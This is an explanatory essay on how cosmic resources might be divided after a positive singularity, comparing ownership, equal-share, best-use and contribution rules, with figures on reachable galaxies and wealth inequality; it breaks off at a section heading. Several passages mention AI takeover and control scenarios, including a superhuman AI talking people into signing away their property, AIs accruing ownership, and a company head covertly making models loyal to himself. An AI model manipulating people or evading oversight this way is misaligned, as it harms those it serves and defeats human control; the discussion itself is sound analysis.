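# Dividing resources after a positive singularity, and whether the present generation may use them for its own ends

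## What would be divided, and what the dispute is about

A technological singularity is a hypothetical moment when artificial intelligence (AI) far surpasses human ability and begins to change the world faster than people can foresee or control. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a Californian institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes the usual mechanism, an "intelligence explosion". A machine improves its own design, the improved machine makes further improvements, and the process ends in a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. Such a transition could go very badly for people. In a positive singularity, people survive and the AI does what it should.

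Success of this kind would raise the question of who should own resources. Most people now live by selling their labour. Once machines do nearly all the work, income would come mainly from controlling the energy and matter that machines run on. The same machines could reach resources in space that have no owner now, including the energy of other stars, which nobody can yet use. Some person or rule would have to assign these resources, and an AI able to enforce the first division could make it permanent.

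The division would affect two groups. Present people are those alive when the division takes place, or at some earlier date that everyone agrees on. Later people are everyone who comes into existence afterwards, including digital minds, which would run on computers. Only present people can take part in the decision.

### How much there is

Sunlight limits the energy that could be divided on Earth. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a June 2024 podcast interview, the researcher Carl Shulman starts from the solar energy that strikes the top of the atmosphere, about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Humanity now uses roughly 10¹³ watts. Machines that captured 5 to 10 per cent of the sunlight would supply 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 1.25 to 2.5 million watts for each of 8 billion people, which Shulman rounds to a million.

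A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100. If machines merely matched that efficiency, one person's million watts would power 50,000 brains' worth of AI or 10,000 robots of human size. Paying people to do that much mental work around the clock, at a present-day wage of $100 an hour, would cost about $44 billion a year (Shulman puts it above $50 billion). The economy on Earth couldn't grow much beyond this, because its waste heat would make the planet too hot to live on. The rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy, and room to shed heat.

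A rule that gave everyone even a small share of the total would end material poverty. Scott Alexander makes this point jokingly in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a January 2026 essay for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear missing out. He writes that even if a few oligarchs took everything, the worst case would be a habitable moon in a galaxy belonging to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate. The dispute is mostly about resources beyond anyone's ordinary needs.

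Most of it lies in other galaxies. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, which carries distant galaxies out of reach for good. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today can reach only galaxies that now lie within 16.5 billion light years. That sphere holds less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe. With about 0.0009 galaxies in each cube of space a million light years on a side, the count is:

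(4/3) × π × 16,500³ × 0.0009 ≈ 17 billion galaxies

Ord estimates that there are 17.5 billion reachable galaxies, which he rounds up to 20 billion because the inputs are uncertain. Divided among 8 billion people, that is 2.2 galaxies each, or 2.5 using the rounded figure, hence "two to three galaxies per person". The result depends heavily on how fast spacecraft can travel, since the reachable volume grows with the cube of their speed.

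| Assumption | Galaxies | Galaxies per person, among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Travel near the speed of light, leaving now | 20 billion | 2.5 |
| The same, leaving a billion years from now | 16 billion | 2 |
| Travel at half the speed of light | 2.5 billion | 0.3 |
| Travel at a tenth of the speed of light | 20 million | 0.0025 (one for every 400 people) |
| Only galaxies from which a traveller or signal could return | 2 billion | 0.25 |

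About three galaxies become unreachable each year, or one part in 5 billion of the total, so a delay of 50 million years would lose about 1 per cent. There is therefore no physical reason to settle the division in a hurry, although there might be political reasons.

The number of galaxies is also a poor measure of a share, because many of them are tiny. Ord's figure for the density of galaxies comes from *The Evolution of Galaxy Number Density at z < 8 and its Implications*, in which Conselice and colleagues (2016) counted galaxies down to a million times the mass of the Sun. Ord estimates that all the galaxies together give off about a billion times as much light as the Milky Way. An equal share would then be an eighth of the Milky Way's output, rather less than "two to three galaxies" suggests. Counting stars gives a larger share. Ord puts the total between 10²¹ and 10²³, or 125 billion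 to 12.5 trillion per person. *A Map of the Universe* gives 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach of our radio signals, near the low end of Ord's range. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI, gives only 4 × 10²⁰, or 50 billion per person.

Arbital estimates that a star surrounded by solar panels could power computers running about 10⁴² operations a second. If a human-like mind needs some 10¹⁶ operations a second, one star could support 10²⁶ minds, which the entry lowers to "at minimum" 10²⁵, or about a million billion times the number of people alive now. The entry calls the later steps of the calculation extreme handwaving, and the whole calculation presupposes that a mind on a computer has a life worth counting. Even so, the figure explains why people who care about later lives don't see the distant galaxies as a luxury.

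Ord also assumes that no alien civilisation has a claim on the same region and that dark energy, the unknown form of energy that drives the accelerating expansion, stays constant. The Dunlap Institute's *Largest 3D map of the universe points to evolving dark energy* describes signs in a survey of 15 million galaxies and quasars that dark energy may be weakening, and Nautilus' *Stranger Things in the Universe* rates the newer results from the same instrument as highly suggestive but not conclusive. If dark energy varied only modestly, the reachable universe would still be finite and the picture much the same. If the expansion stopped accelerating, the limit on reachable galaxies would vanish, though Ord suspects that decaying matter and rival civilisations would still keep anyone's usable share finite.

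An owner who stayed on Earth would get no income from most galaxies in the endowment, because nothing could ever come back from them, as the last row of the table implies. The owner could only make a one-time decision about what should happen there. Ownership would also be hard to enforce. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, those in neighbouring galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years.

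Some people doubt that present property titles would count for anything. *Dos Capital* includes remarks by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who compares relying on human property law when facing a superintelligence to waving a crayoned card at the sea. It also includes remarks by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and says that property has not historically survived changes of this size. Yudkowsky's objection applies mainly to an AI that does not care about people, which a positive singularity excludes by definition. Habryka's also applies to a positive singularity, because present ownership would carry over only if someone chose to preserve it.

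### Utility functions, utilitarians and returns

A utility function ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them. The ranking need not be selfish. For example, a father who would rather be poor with thriving children than rich with miserable ones has a utility function that ranks the first outcome higher.

A utilitarian holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, whoever has it and whenever they live. A utilitarian would therefore choose happy lives for two strangers in a billion years over an equally happy life for one friend today. Many people would choose the friend, but they may still be generous. They might, for example, give half of a galaxy to descendants, to strangers or to the preservation of wild planets. They differ from utilitarians in how much weight they give others, and in whether they think distance in time or kinship may reduce that weight.

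Returns are linear if each extra unit of a resource is worth as much as the last, and diminishing if it is worth less. A utilitarian who wants to fill galaxies with happy lives values the tenth galaxy as much as the first, but someone who wants a beautiful house gains almost nothing from a tenth mansion. A person with linear returns is also indifferent between one galaxy for certain and a coin flip for two or none, while a person with diminishing returns takes the certain one.

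Self-interested goals can also have linear returns. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a post from July 2026, contrasts the floor space of mansions, where extra value falls off fast, with years of life, which rise almost in proportion to the resources a person controls. On that view, an entirely self-interested owner might want a thousand galaxies to live a thousand times longer than one galaxy would allow.

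### The exchange of 2023 and 2024

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, asked how resources should be divided after a positive singularity in a September 2023 post on LessWrong. His first answer was that people would by then have a trustworthy superintelligence and should ask it. He still discussed the question because what people expect affects what they do beforehand. Someone who thinks the owners of AI will inherit the galaxies has a reason to gain control of AI now.

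Hubinger listed four rules for dividing future resources. The ownership rule divides them in proportion to what people own or control now. The equal-shares rule divides them equally among present people. The best-use rule directs them to whatever produces the most value, with no special weight for present people. The past-contribution rule divides them in proportion to the good that people did beforehand, as judged in hindsight. He thought no single rule was adequate and leaned towards a mixture of best use and past contribution. He warned that equal shares would make present people oligarchs over everyone who comes later, "a sort of tyranny of the present".

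*If the stars were given out today* shows how much the results of different rules can differ. It divides 2 × 10²¹ stars in proportion to present wealth, so each dollar brings 4.4 million stars. The two-fifths of humanity with less than $10,000 would get about 3 billion stars each, and people with more than a million dollars would get nearly 8 trillion on average. Equal shares would give everyone 250 billion.

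Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, defended equal shares among present people in a February 2024 reply. She saw nothing wrong with a "tyranny of the present", because she takes rationality to mean pursuing one's own utility function. She argued that utilitarians who want more for later people should give it from their own share. In her view, demanding that she give up part of hers is defection, which in game theory means taking an advantage that leaves everyone worse off if all do the same.

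A reader then offered an argument meant to work even for someone who did not value other people. Kosoy objected that she had said only that she was not a utilitarian, which she considered very different from not valuing other people. Her dispute with Hubinger is therefore partly about whether present people have the authority to decide how much later people get, or whether later people have a claim that no present owner can override.

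### Four claims open to evidence

The two sides disagree about who has the authority to decide, which no measurement can settle. They also rely on predictions about what people would do with such wealth, and evidence could bear on at least four of these predictions.

1. *Present people would neglect later people.* Rule by present owners is much less alarming if the owners are kind. One per cent of an equal share is 2.5 billion stars, so even a faint concern for later people could provide for enormous numbers of them. Indifference would be another matter, particularly towards digital minds that an owner creates and controls. What people now give, save and vote for on behalf of those who come after them is indirect evidence, from a world where generosity costs far more.

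2. *Equal shares would waste most of the possible value.* Owners can mean well and still choose badly. *The most important thing we'll ever do* recalls that people kept slaves and beat children for much of history, and infers that we are probably making errors as grave, which settlers could copy irreversibly across the universe. The loss would be largest if value rises linearly with resources, for then a galaxy put to a poor use is a whole galaxy's worth gone. Reliance on a single judgement of the best use carries the same danger, with fewer chances that somebody gets it right.

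3. *Some rules set off a race.* Hubinger feared that people who expect the ownership rule will spend on controlling AI what they should have spent on making it safe. He also saw a reason under equal shares to multiply the people who hold one's ideals. Kosoy replied that too little time remains for this to matter much, and that present people could otherwise agree not to compete. Since a reckless race might forfeit the positive singularity itself, this claim bears on people who care nothing about the distant future.

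4. *Shares once given out would be sold and concentrated.* A person with diminishing returns has little use for a second galaxy, and a person with linear returns wants every one on offer, so both gain from a sale. An equal division might then last no longer than the first round of trading. Whether that is bad depends on the buyers, and on whether the sellers understand what they are giving up. *On Owning Galaxies* is pessimistic about sales to AI systems: a vastly superhuman AI could get people to sign away everything they own in a perfectly legal contract.

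## Proposals to divide by present ownership or by equal shares

### Ownership by default

The ownership rule could take effect without anyone choosing it. If AI companies earn most of the world's income and the law stays as it is, their profits will go to their shareholders, who can spend the money on more machines, then on spacecraft, and claim whatever the spacecraft reach. Everyone else will get what owners, charities or governments decide to pass on.

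A company's charter can determine who receives its profits. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used to cap its investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to a non-profit. Scott Alexander guesses, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, that the plan was to pay most of that further profit to the public. At the end of 2024 the company announced it would change this structure, and one investor reported a lot of talk about removing the cap.

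In a variant of the rule, shares follow bargaining power instead of legal title. A government that controlled the chip factories could demand a share without owning any stock, while a small shareholder might get nothing for her stock. Alexander describes a similar arrangement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), his summary of a scenario for the years to 2040. In this arrangement, countries or companies build their own values into their AIs, and the AIs then bargain to settle conflicts. Countries with no advanced AI would have little to offer in such a bargain.

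In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel work out how ownership by default would affect inequality. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that fortunes tend to grow from generation to generation unless taxes, wars or spendthrift heirs reduce them. They think this wasn't true in the past but will be in the future.

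They think he was wrong about the past because capital has needed labour. Capital means everything productive other than labour, such as a barber's scissors or a factory. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. So as the rich accumulate capital, each extra unit earns less and each hour of work earns more. This has kept capital's share of income in developed countries between 20 and 40 per cent. Robots that can do all the work would remove this limit because they would stay useful however many there were, and their owners' share of income would rise towards 100 per cent.

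Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies, Trammell and Patel put it well above 0.9. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of those shares and the poorest half own 1 per cent. If Americans divided a galaxy in proportion to their shareholdings, the richest 1 per cent of households would get on average 54 times what an equal division would give them, and the poorest half would get a fiftieth.

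The gap could also keep growing. When all income comes from capital, a person who saves a fraction *s* of it and earns a return *r* has a fortune that grows at the rate *s* × *r*. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes and earn 20 per cent a year. One saves 90 per cent of her income and the other saves 80 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 18 and 16 per cent a year:

(1.18 / 1.16)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5.5

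The first is five and a half times as rich after a century, and more than 26 million times as rich after a thousand years. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would end up with those who start richest, save most, take the right amount of risk for long-run growth and stop their heirs from spending the money. When Patel introduced *Capital in the 22nd Century* to his own readers, he said that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control all the galaxies.

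People born later would depend on inheritance, because their work would be worth little. A child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. A family that spent its fortune could almost never recover.

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steep worldwide tax on capital. They expect it to be difficult, because robot factories can go anywhere, including international waters and outer space, where no country can tax them. They also expect the tax to slow growth by discouraging saving. But they point out that a tax on land has neither drawback, since landlords cannot move the land or make less of it. Galaxies are like land in this respect, so the main economic arguments against redistributing capital are much weaker for the cosmic endowment than for the machines that would develop it.

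Alexander expects less divergence. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns about the same return, and the distribution of wealth stays the same instead of becoming more unequal. He thinks voters might well tax immortal plutocrats who don't work more heavily than they tax entrepreneurs now. He also notes that with about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, most settlers would never meet a billionaire.

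Alexander's figures imply a different division, between generations. Suppose investments at first grew a thousandfold a year and everyone received a basic income of $50,000. A person who invested half of it would have $25 million after one year. Alexander imagines a population a thousand years later, with 8 billion people who were alive at the transition and 92 billion born since. The first group would have had a thousand years to invest, and he writes that they would be "as gods" to the newcomers. Even people who owned almost nothing at the transition could become the kind of ruling class that Hubinger feared.

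*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) predicts the opposite, that human owners of every kind would not by default remain a class living off AI, even if people owned all the capital at the start and the rule of law held. Fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, and investors can't buy a slice of everything because they lack the information to value it. AIs would have better information, so ownership would gradually pass to them through ordinary business. Even in a positive singularity, where AIs don't rob people, they could gain ownership by investing better than people do, unless someone designs them to invest only on people's behalf.

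### A division in proportion to wealth

*If the stars were given out today* calculates how resources would be divided under the ownership rule. It uses an estimate by the bank UBS that the world's wealth was $450 trillion in 2022, and it covers two cases, in which people settle either the whole reachable universe or only the Milky Way.

| Net worth | Share of people | Share of wealth | Stars each, reachable universe | Stars each, Milky Way only |
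|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.5% | 3.2 billion | 0.16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | 74 billion | 3.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | 600 billion | 30 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | 7.9 trillion | 400 |
| *Equal shares, for comparison* | 100% | | 250 billion | 12.5 |

If resources were divided by present ownership, the 26 people with more than $50 billion would each get about 5 million Milky Ways' worth of stars in the larger case. Anyone who owns less than the world average, about $56,000 on these figures, would get more from equal shares. At least three-quarters of humanity own less than that.

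The choice of rule matters more to the poor if there is less to divide. Each person in even the poorest group would have billions of stars if the whole reachable universe were available, but six of them would have to share one star if only the Milky Way were.

In these figures, a dollar in a house counts as the same size of claim as a dollar in an AI company. Trammell and Patel's argument suggests that this overstates ordinary households' share. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is in property, typically their homes, and a cheap house would contribute nothing to an automated economy.

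### Whether markets would still be useful

Hubinger argued in February 2024 that people shouldn't keep capitalism after a singularity. He considered what capitalism does well now and concluded that the reasons for it would no longer apply.

One reason is that almost everyone has work to sell, which gives them an income and some choice about how to live, but machines would end that. Another is that prices combine scattered information about what people want and what things cost to make, though a superintelligence could presumably gather this information in other ways. A third is that people who invest well get more to invest, so capital tends to move towards those who use it well. Trammell and Patel agree that this would change, since individual talent for investing would no longer matter once AIs made the decisions.

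Dagon, a regular commenter on LessWrong, replied that stock markets and price discovery are a small part of capitalism, and that he cared more about voluntary trade. He wrote that most people in history have had few choices, and that those with the fewest have been the least free to trade their labour or resources. This argument is weaker once labour is worthless, because people with nothing to sell can't benefit from the freedom to sell, but that is less of a problem if everyone starts with a share of something valuable.

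Prices might also survive for practical reasons. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that abundance would still be finite, and that wherever many parties trade there are prices, even if people never see them. Only a single AI that planned the whole economy would eliminate them.

All these replies are about trade after the division, and trade can start from any division. Trammell and Patel mention an economy in which the state owns all the capital, AI entrepreneurs compete, experiment and respond to prices, and citizens get cash and decide what to consume. A defence of markets is therefore compatible with equal shares, and it gives no particular reason to start from the wealth people hold today.

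### Whether present claims would survive

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, objected in January 2026 that discussing the ownership of galaxies shows a lack of imagination. Property rights depend on someone able to enforce them. The Aztecs were rich but militarily weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. A superintelligence would be far more powerful than any court or government, so nobody could make it honor the property titles it inherited, which would be only entries in a database.

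Much of Lermen's argument concerns an AI that doesn't care about people, but he argues that shareholders would also lose their claims under the two kinds of AI that do what somebody wants. If the head of an AI company had an AI loyal only to him, Lermen doubts that he would step down just because his board had the legal right to dismiss him. An AI that aimed to serve humanity's interests, Lermen argues, would have no reason to preserve "the arbitrary distribution of wealth" that existed on the day it took over.

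Alexander gave the best answer by describing a third kind of AI. Companies now train their models to follow a written specification, which tells them to serve users, obey the law and defer to certain authorities, much as a good remote worker would. He doubts that there will be time to replace this approach before superintelligence arrives. A company head who wanted an AI loyal to himself would have to replace his safety staff with accomplices competent enough not to destroy the world. They would then need months to alter every important model without anyone alerting the government. The people in charge would also be wealthy and benefit from the existing order. Money might then survive because nobody had both the motive and the opportunity to abolish it.

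Other readers answered that a whole company could exploit the rest of the world as easily as its head could exploit the company. One pointed out that technological change has often brought new elites to power, as when industrialists displaced landed aristocrats. Alexander claims only that the survival of property rights is one plausible outcome among many.

His answer explains how present claims could survive but gives no reason why they should. If they survived, it would be because AIs followed instructions that nobody had changed. The same AIs could enforce equal shares if instructed to. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes a related tension in Trammell and Patel's essay. They assume that property rights will last indefinitely, even over galaxies, but call for heavy taxes on wealth. He considers such taxes the central benign example of not respecting private property.

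### Who gets an equal share

The equal-shares rule needs a date for deciding who is on the list of recipients. If that date is the day of the division, everyone alive then, including infants, gets one share, and a child born the next day gets only what others give her. An earlier date that everyone agrees on in advance would exclude more people but leave no time to create extra claimants.

Without a cut-off, the rule would reward reproduction. Alexander points out that rich people could pay for artificial wombs and robot nannies and have thousands or millions of children, so anyone who promised a payment to every person would have to limit the number of people. Copying a digital mind would be easier still. One suggestion on LessWrong is to count all copies of a person as a single claimant, but someone would then have to decide when a copy had changed enough to be a different person.

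The cut-off also determines how much present people keep. If Alexander's 92 billion descendants counted too, each share would fall from 250 billion stars to 20 billion. Counting every digital mind that a settled universe could hold would shrink each share to almost nothing. Kosoy's version of the rule avoids this by leaving out all later people.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that giving people equal shares they could trade would achieve a fifth or a tenth of the value of the best use. The estimate is his personal judgement about how people would use and exchange their shares, and it depends on what counts as valuable.

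Suppose that only the best use of resources has any significant value. The guessed loss of a factor of 5 to 10 then means that 10 to 20 per cent of resources go to that use. If 2 per cent of present people wanted to use their shares that way, they would have to end up with five to ten times what they started with, by buying shares, receiving gifts or persuading other owners.

On Greenblatt's figures, equal shares would lose 80 or 90 per cent of the possible value, which would be immense for a utilitarian with linear returns. Equal shares could still be the better choice, because an attempt to impose the best use might fail. On the same figures, such a utilitarian should prefer equal shares to any plan that had less than a 10 to 20 per cent chance of achieving the best use and would otherwise achieve nothing.

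### Whether people may sell their shares

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, makes tradable claims central to the division of space. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Meanwhile, slightly less capable AIs do most of the work, and every citizen receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

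In the epilogue, a tenth of the claims on space then go to people who behaved altruistically. The rest are distributed widely, and owners can trade their claims for assets on Earth. Some people buy up others' galaxies, so the old distribution of wealth reappears in space, and one class of people is permanently poorer, though rich by 2026 standards. The epilogue presents this as a tolerable drawback.

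Alexander reports that the writers moved this material out of the main text because they worried that officials in Washington would find talk of galaxy auctions too strange. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the writers said the epilogue is a sketch meant to make the solutions concrete. The writer added that in practice people should mostly hand such questions to the AIs, which was also Hubinger's first answer in 2023.

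People who sold their equal shares early could get very little, because the price depends on how much wealth buyers have on Earth at the time. Suppose everyone received a share tomorrow, and millionaires, who own 47.5 per cent of the world's wealth, offered half their fortunes for everybody else's shares. The offer would total about $107 trillion for 7.9 billion people, so each would get roughly $13,600 for a claim to 250 billion stars. If wealth on Earth first grew a hundredfold, each would get $1.36 million.

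The space governance supplement to *AI 2040* suggests a waiting period before sale, though it calls the idea somewhat paternalistic. This would help by giving owners time to learn what a galaxy could do and to see what others would pay for it. But it would only postpone concentration, since the same people would still want to sell and to buy once the period ended.

The July 2026 reply on LessWrong that compared mansions with years of life goes further and proposes inalienable shares, which owners could not sell, borrow against or lease for a thousand years. The writer cites laws that stop people from selling their organs and Americans from signing away their Social Security benefits, and warns against tradable claims because most Russians sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply. If resources determine how long a person lives, selling them resembles selling one's own future, and the law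 already forbids people to sell themselves into slavery.

An absolute ban would also block exchanges that both sides wanted. A utilitarian could not buy galaxies from people who planned to leave them empty, so the loss that Greenblatt estimated would probably be larger. Under a strict ban on transfers, later people could not receive a galaxy even as a gift. The ban would need an exception for gifts and bequests, and someone would then have to distinguish gifts from disguised sales.

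Releasing resources in stages provides for later people more directly. The supplement suggests distributing 10 per cent of resources now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on. The LessWrong reply proposes dividing only what lies within 1,000 light years and leaving each further shell, also 1,000 light years thick, to some future competition or civic process. The first shell holds about 2 parts in 10²² of the volume out to 16.5 billion light years, and more than 16 million shells would remain. Later people would therefore divide nearly everything, compared with nine tenths under the supplement's scheme.

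Waiting a thousand years would lose only about 3,000 galaxies out of 20 billion, and it would let people correct mistakes between rounds. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space for a similar reason, to avoid forcing civilisation onto one path too early, and says that new global institutions should be explicitly temporary.

Two problems remain. Those who did well in the first round could use their resources to win the next one, for example by making themselves more intelligent, so later rounds would need some correction for existing advantages. Someone would also have to guard the reserve. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could seize unowned resources in the solar system and make its lead permanent.

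To deal with theft, the supplement proposes putting an AI guard on every probe sent to settle another star. Forethought has worked this idea out in more detail. The guard would stay stronger than anyone in the new settlement and would let no further probes leave without a copy of itself. It would also enforce contracts, which matters for tradable shares because a buyer millions of light years away can't check that the seller has delivered. The dangers are that bad rules could last forever and that a single flaw could disable every guard at once. The researchers would probably oppose their own proposal without a guarantee that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

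### Shares that governments hold for their citizens

Governments might insist on administering their citizens' shares, since they already keep records of who is alive. A country with 100 million people would then control 1.25 per cent of the reachable universe, or about 25 billion billion stars. If an autocrat ruled it, an equal division among people would in practice give him 100 million shares.

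His power could also last much longer than it would today. Autocrats now need workers to produce wealth and soldiers to put down revolts, and eventually they die. Trammell and Patel note that a state with a robotic army could suppress a revolution without any popular support. Medicine might also remove death as a limit. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that democracies, too, could become autocratic once neither the economy nor the army needs people.

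In the *AI 2040* scenario, AIs take control of nuclear weapons and other ultimate means of control around 2040 and refuse to let anyone use them for a coup. Alexander explains that the American president and China's leader would still make day-to-day decisions. This safeguard protects against someone who tries to seize power, but less against a ruler who already holds it lawfully and decides what to do with his citizens' galaxies.

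Giving the shares directly to individuals would reduce the danger, though a government could still tax the shares or threaten their owners. Making the shares inalienable might help, because a citizen couldn't sign hers over under pressure. For this to work, the AI guards would have to obey the citizen even when her government objected.

### Control over capital on Earth

The question of who holds the share also arises for the robots and data centres on Earth. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals for sharing the wealth this capital produces by how much control they give people over the capital itself.

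Philanthropy ranks lowest. Owners give to everyone else because other owners expect them to, and recipients control none of the capital. A universal basic income ranks next, with the government paying everyone cash. Citizens influence the capital only by voting for representatives, who can tax and regulate companies.

A sovereign wealth fund gives somewhat more control. The government owns shares on behalf of its citizens, as in Alaska, where the fund pays out dividends. The government can vote as a shareholder and still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves, so they vote and collect dividends directly. Citizens have the most control when each person owns particular machines and has a switch that can stop or even destroy them. Trammell and Ho include these kill switches mainly to show the principle. Stopping a machine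 would replace striking, which gives workers no leverage once nobody needs their labour.

Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a democratic fund that used its shareholder votes aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than millions of small shareholders acting separately. But the government would hold that influence, which creates the danger of autocracy.

Control matters if the payments might otherwise stop. Some people argue that democracy and the welfare state grew because industry needed educated workers, who could organise and strike, and that both could disappear once workers are no longer needed. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic. Rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. A basic income could last in the same way, though it would depend on the wealthy continuing to cooperate with the state.

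Even someone who wants citizens to own capital could prefer a basic income, since people could use the cash to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons for the government to provide capital directly. People might save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership might protect everyone from domination by a few, a benefit that no individual buyer would take into account. And a large fund might get better returns than small investors, because the most profitable private companies often accept only large investors.

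The first two reasons also support limits on selling galaxies. The case for basic income applies less well to space, because a person who spends this year's income badly receives another payment next year, but someone who sells her only claim on the cosmic endowment does not get another.

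## Proposals to divide by best use or by past contribution

Owners can waste what they hold, whether they received it as profits or as an equal share. The best-use rule replaces owners with an AI that has the right goals. The AI keeps control of all the resources and gives present people only what it judges best to give them. Hubinger thought this was in some sense the right thing to do, and close to what he would ideally want.

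### Two meanings of best use

Hubinger grouped together two instructions that could lead to very different results. One is to maximise total wellbeing, as a utilitarian would. The AI estimates how much wellbeing each possible use of the resources would produce, counting everyone who would exist as a result, and picks the use with the highest total.

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. An AI that followed it would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI following his volition rather than his words would give him box B. Applied to humanity as a whole, the proposal has the AI act where people's better-informed wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

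Extrapolated volition therefore starts from the wishes of people who already exist. Later people count only as far as present people would, on reflection, want them to. If Kosoy still weren't a utilitarian after learning everything relevant, the AI would respect her preference for some people over others rather than correct it. If most people were like her, the AI might give present people far more than an impartial calculation would, and might even hand out equal shares. Hubinger described the best-use rule as giving no special weight to existing people, which is true of extrapolated volition only if reflection makes people impartial.

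Disagreement would also be a problem. Suppose that on reflection 60 per cent of people wanted the distant galaxies full of happy minds and 40 per cent wanted them left wild. If the AI left the galaxies alone because the wishes conflicted, the 40 per cent would get what they wanted, whereas if it followed the majority, the 40 per cent would get nothing. If it gave each side a portion, it would be applying something close to the equal-shares rule.

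Someone would have to decide which instruction to give. In Alexander's summary of *AI 2040* for Astral Codex Ten, people spend part of the 2030s debating how far AIs should follow government orders, follow the general will of humanity, or search for moral truths on their own. Extrapolated volition is one way to make the general will precise. A search for moral truths might lead AIs to maximise wellbeing, or to pursue some value nobody has thought of yet. AI companies are not currently preparing for either. In the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, Alexander writes that aligning an AI to the moral good is very hard, that mainstream research isn't working on it, and that companies have no reason to switch.

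### Minds that use resources better than people do

If the AI maximised total wellbeing, present people might get nothing, because other beings could gain more from the same resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined such a being, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism. It gains so much from each sacrifice by others that utilitarians seem obliged to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think people could build such beings as digital minds, and they list nine ways to do it.

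A digital mind could get more life from the same resources than a person could, partly because it needs no food or housing and doesn't fall ill or grow old. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Computer chips also run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Extra speed requires extra hardware, but until speed nears the limits of technology, doubling the hardware would roughly double the experience. A digital mind could therefore keep benefiting from extra resources at a nearly constant rate long after a person had run out of things to buy.

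Other ways depend on how engineers design the mind. Evolution shaped human feelings to make people reproduce, and happiness was incidental. Boredom dulls repeated pleasures, and hunger regulates the enjoyment of food. Pain may also have evolved to be more intense than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers wouldn't have to copy this imbalance, and could perhaps build minds whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human torments.

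Digital minds could also outweigh people by numbers, since software is easy to copy. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that this confuses groups with individuals. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but fast copying makes a group important without making any member more efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The difference doesn't matter to a utilitarian who adds up wellbeing, but it does to anyone who thinks that no number of small claims can override one person's large claim.

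Shulman and Bostrom state the simple utilitarian conclusion that, once super-beneficiaries exist, people should transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish when it is no longer useful. They don't recommend this, and they note that many ethical views reject it. Some philosophers hold that giving away everything you own goes beyond duty, and that giving away what others own is wrong.

The conclusion also depends heavily on what wellbeing is. If it consists of satisfied preferences, the way to produce it with the fewest resources might be to create minds that want something trivial, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist. Some theories exclude unreasonable preferences, but an AI would need to know which preferences those are. How wellbeing scales with the size of a mind matters too. If wellbeing rises more slowly than the resources needed to build a larger mind, the best use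 of a galaxy is an enormous number of tiny minds, perhaps comparable to insects, and if it rises faster, a few gigantic ones. Human-sized minds would be the best choice only by a coincidence that Shulman and Bostrom find somewhat unlikely.

An AI with a slightly wrong theory of value could fill the reachable universe with something worthless. Even much narrower questions are unsettled. A commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A* points out that the scenario's supplement on space leaves the exact definition of torture to superintelligent AIs, partly because nobody can say precisely what makes an experience bad.

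### Claims that don't depend on utilitarianism

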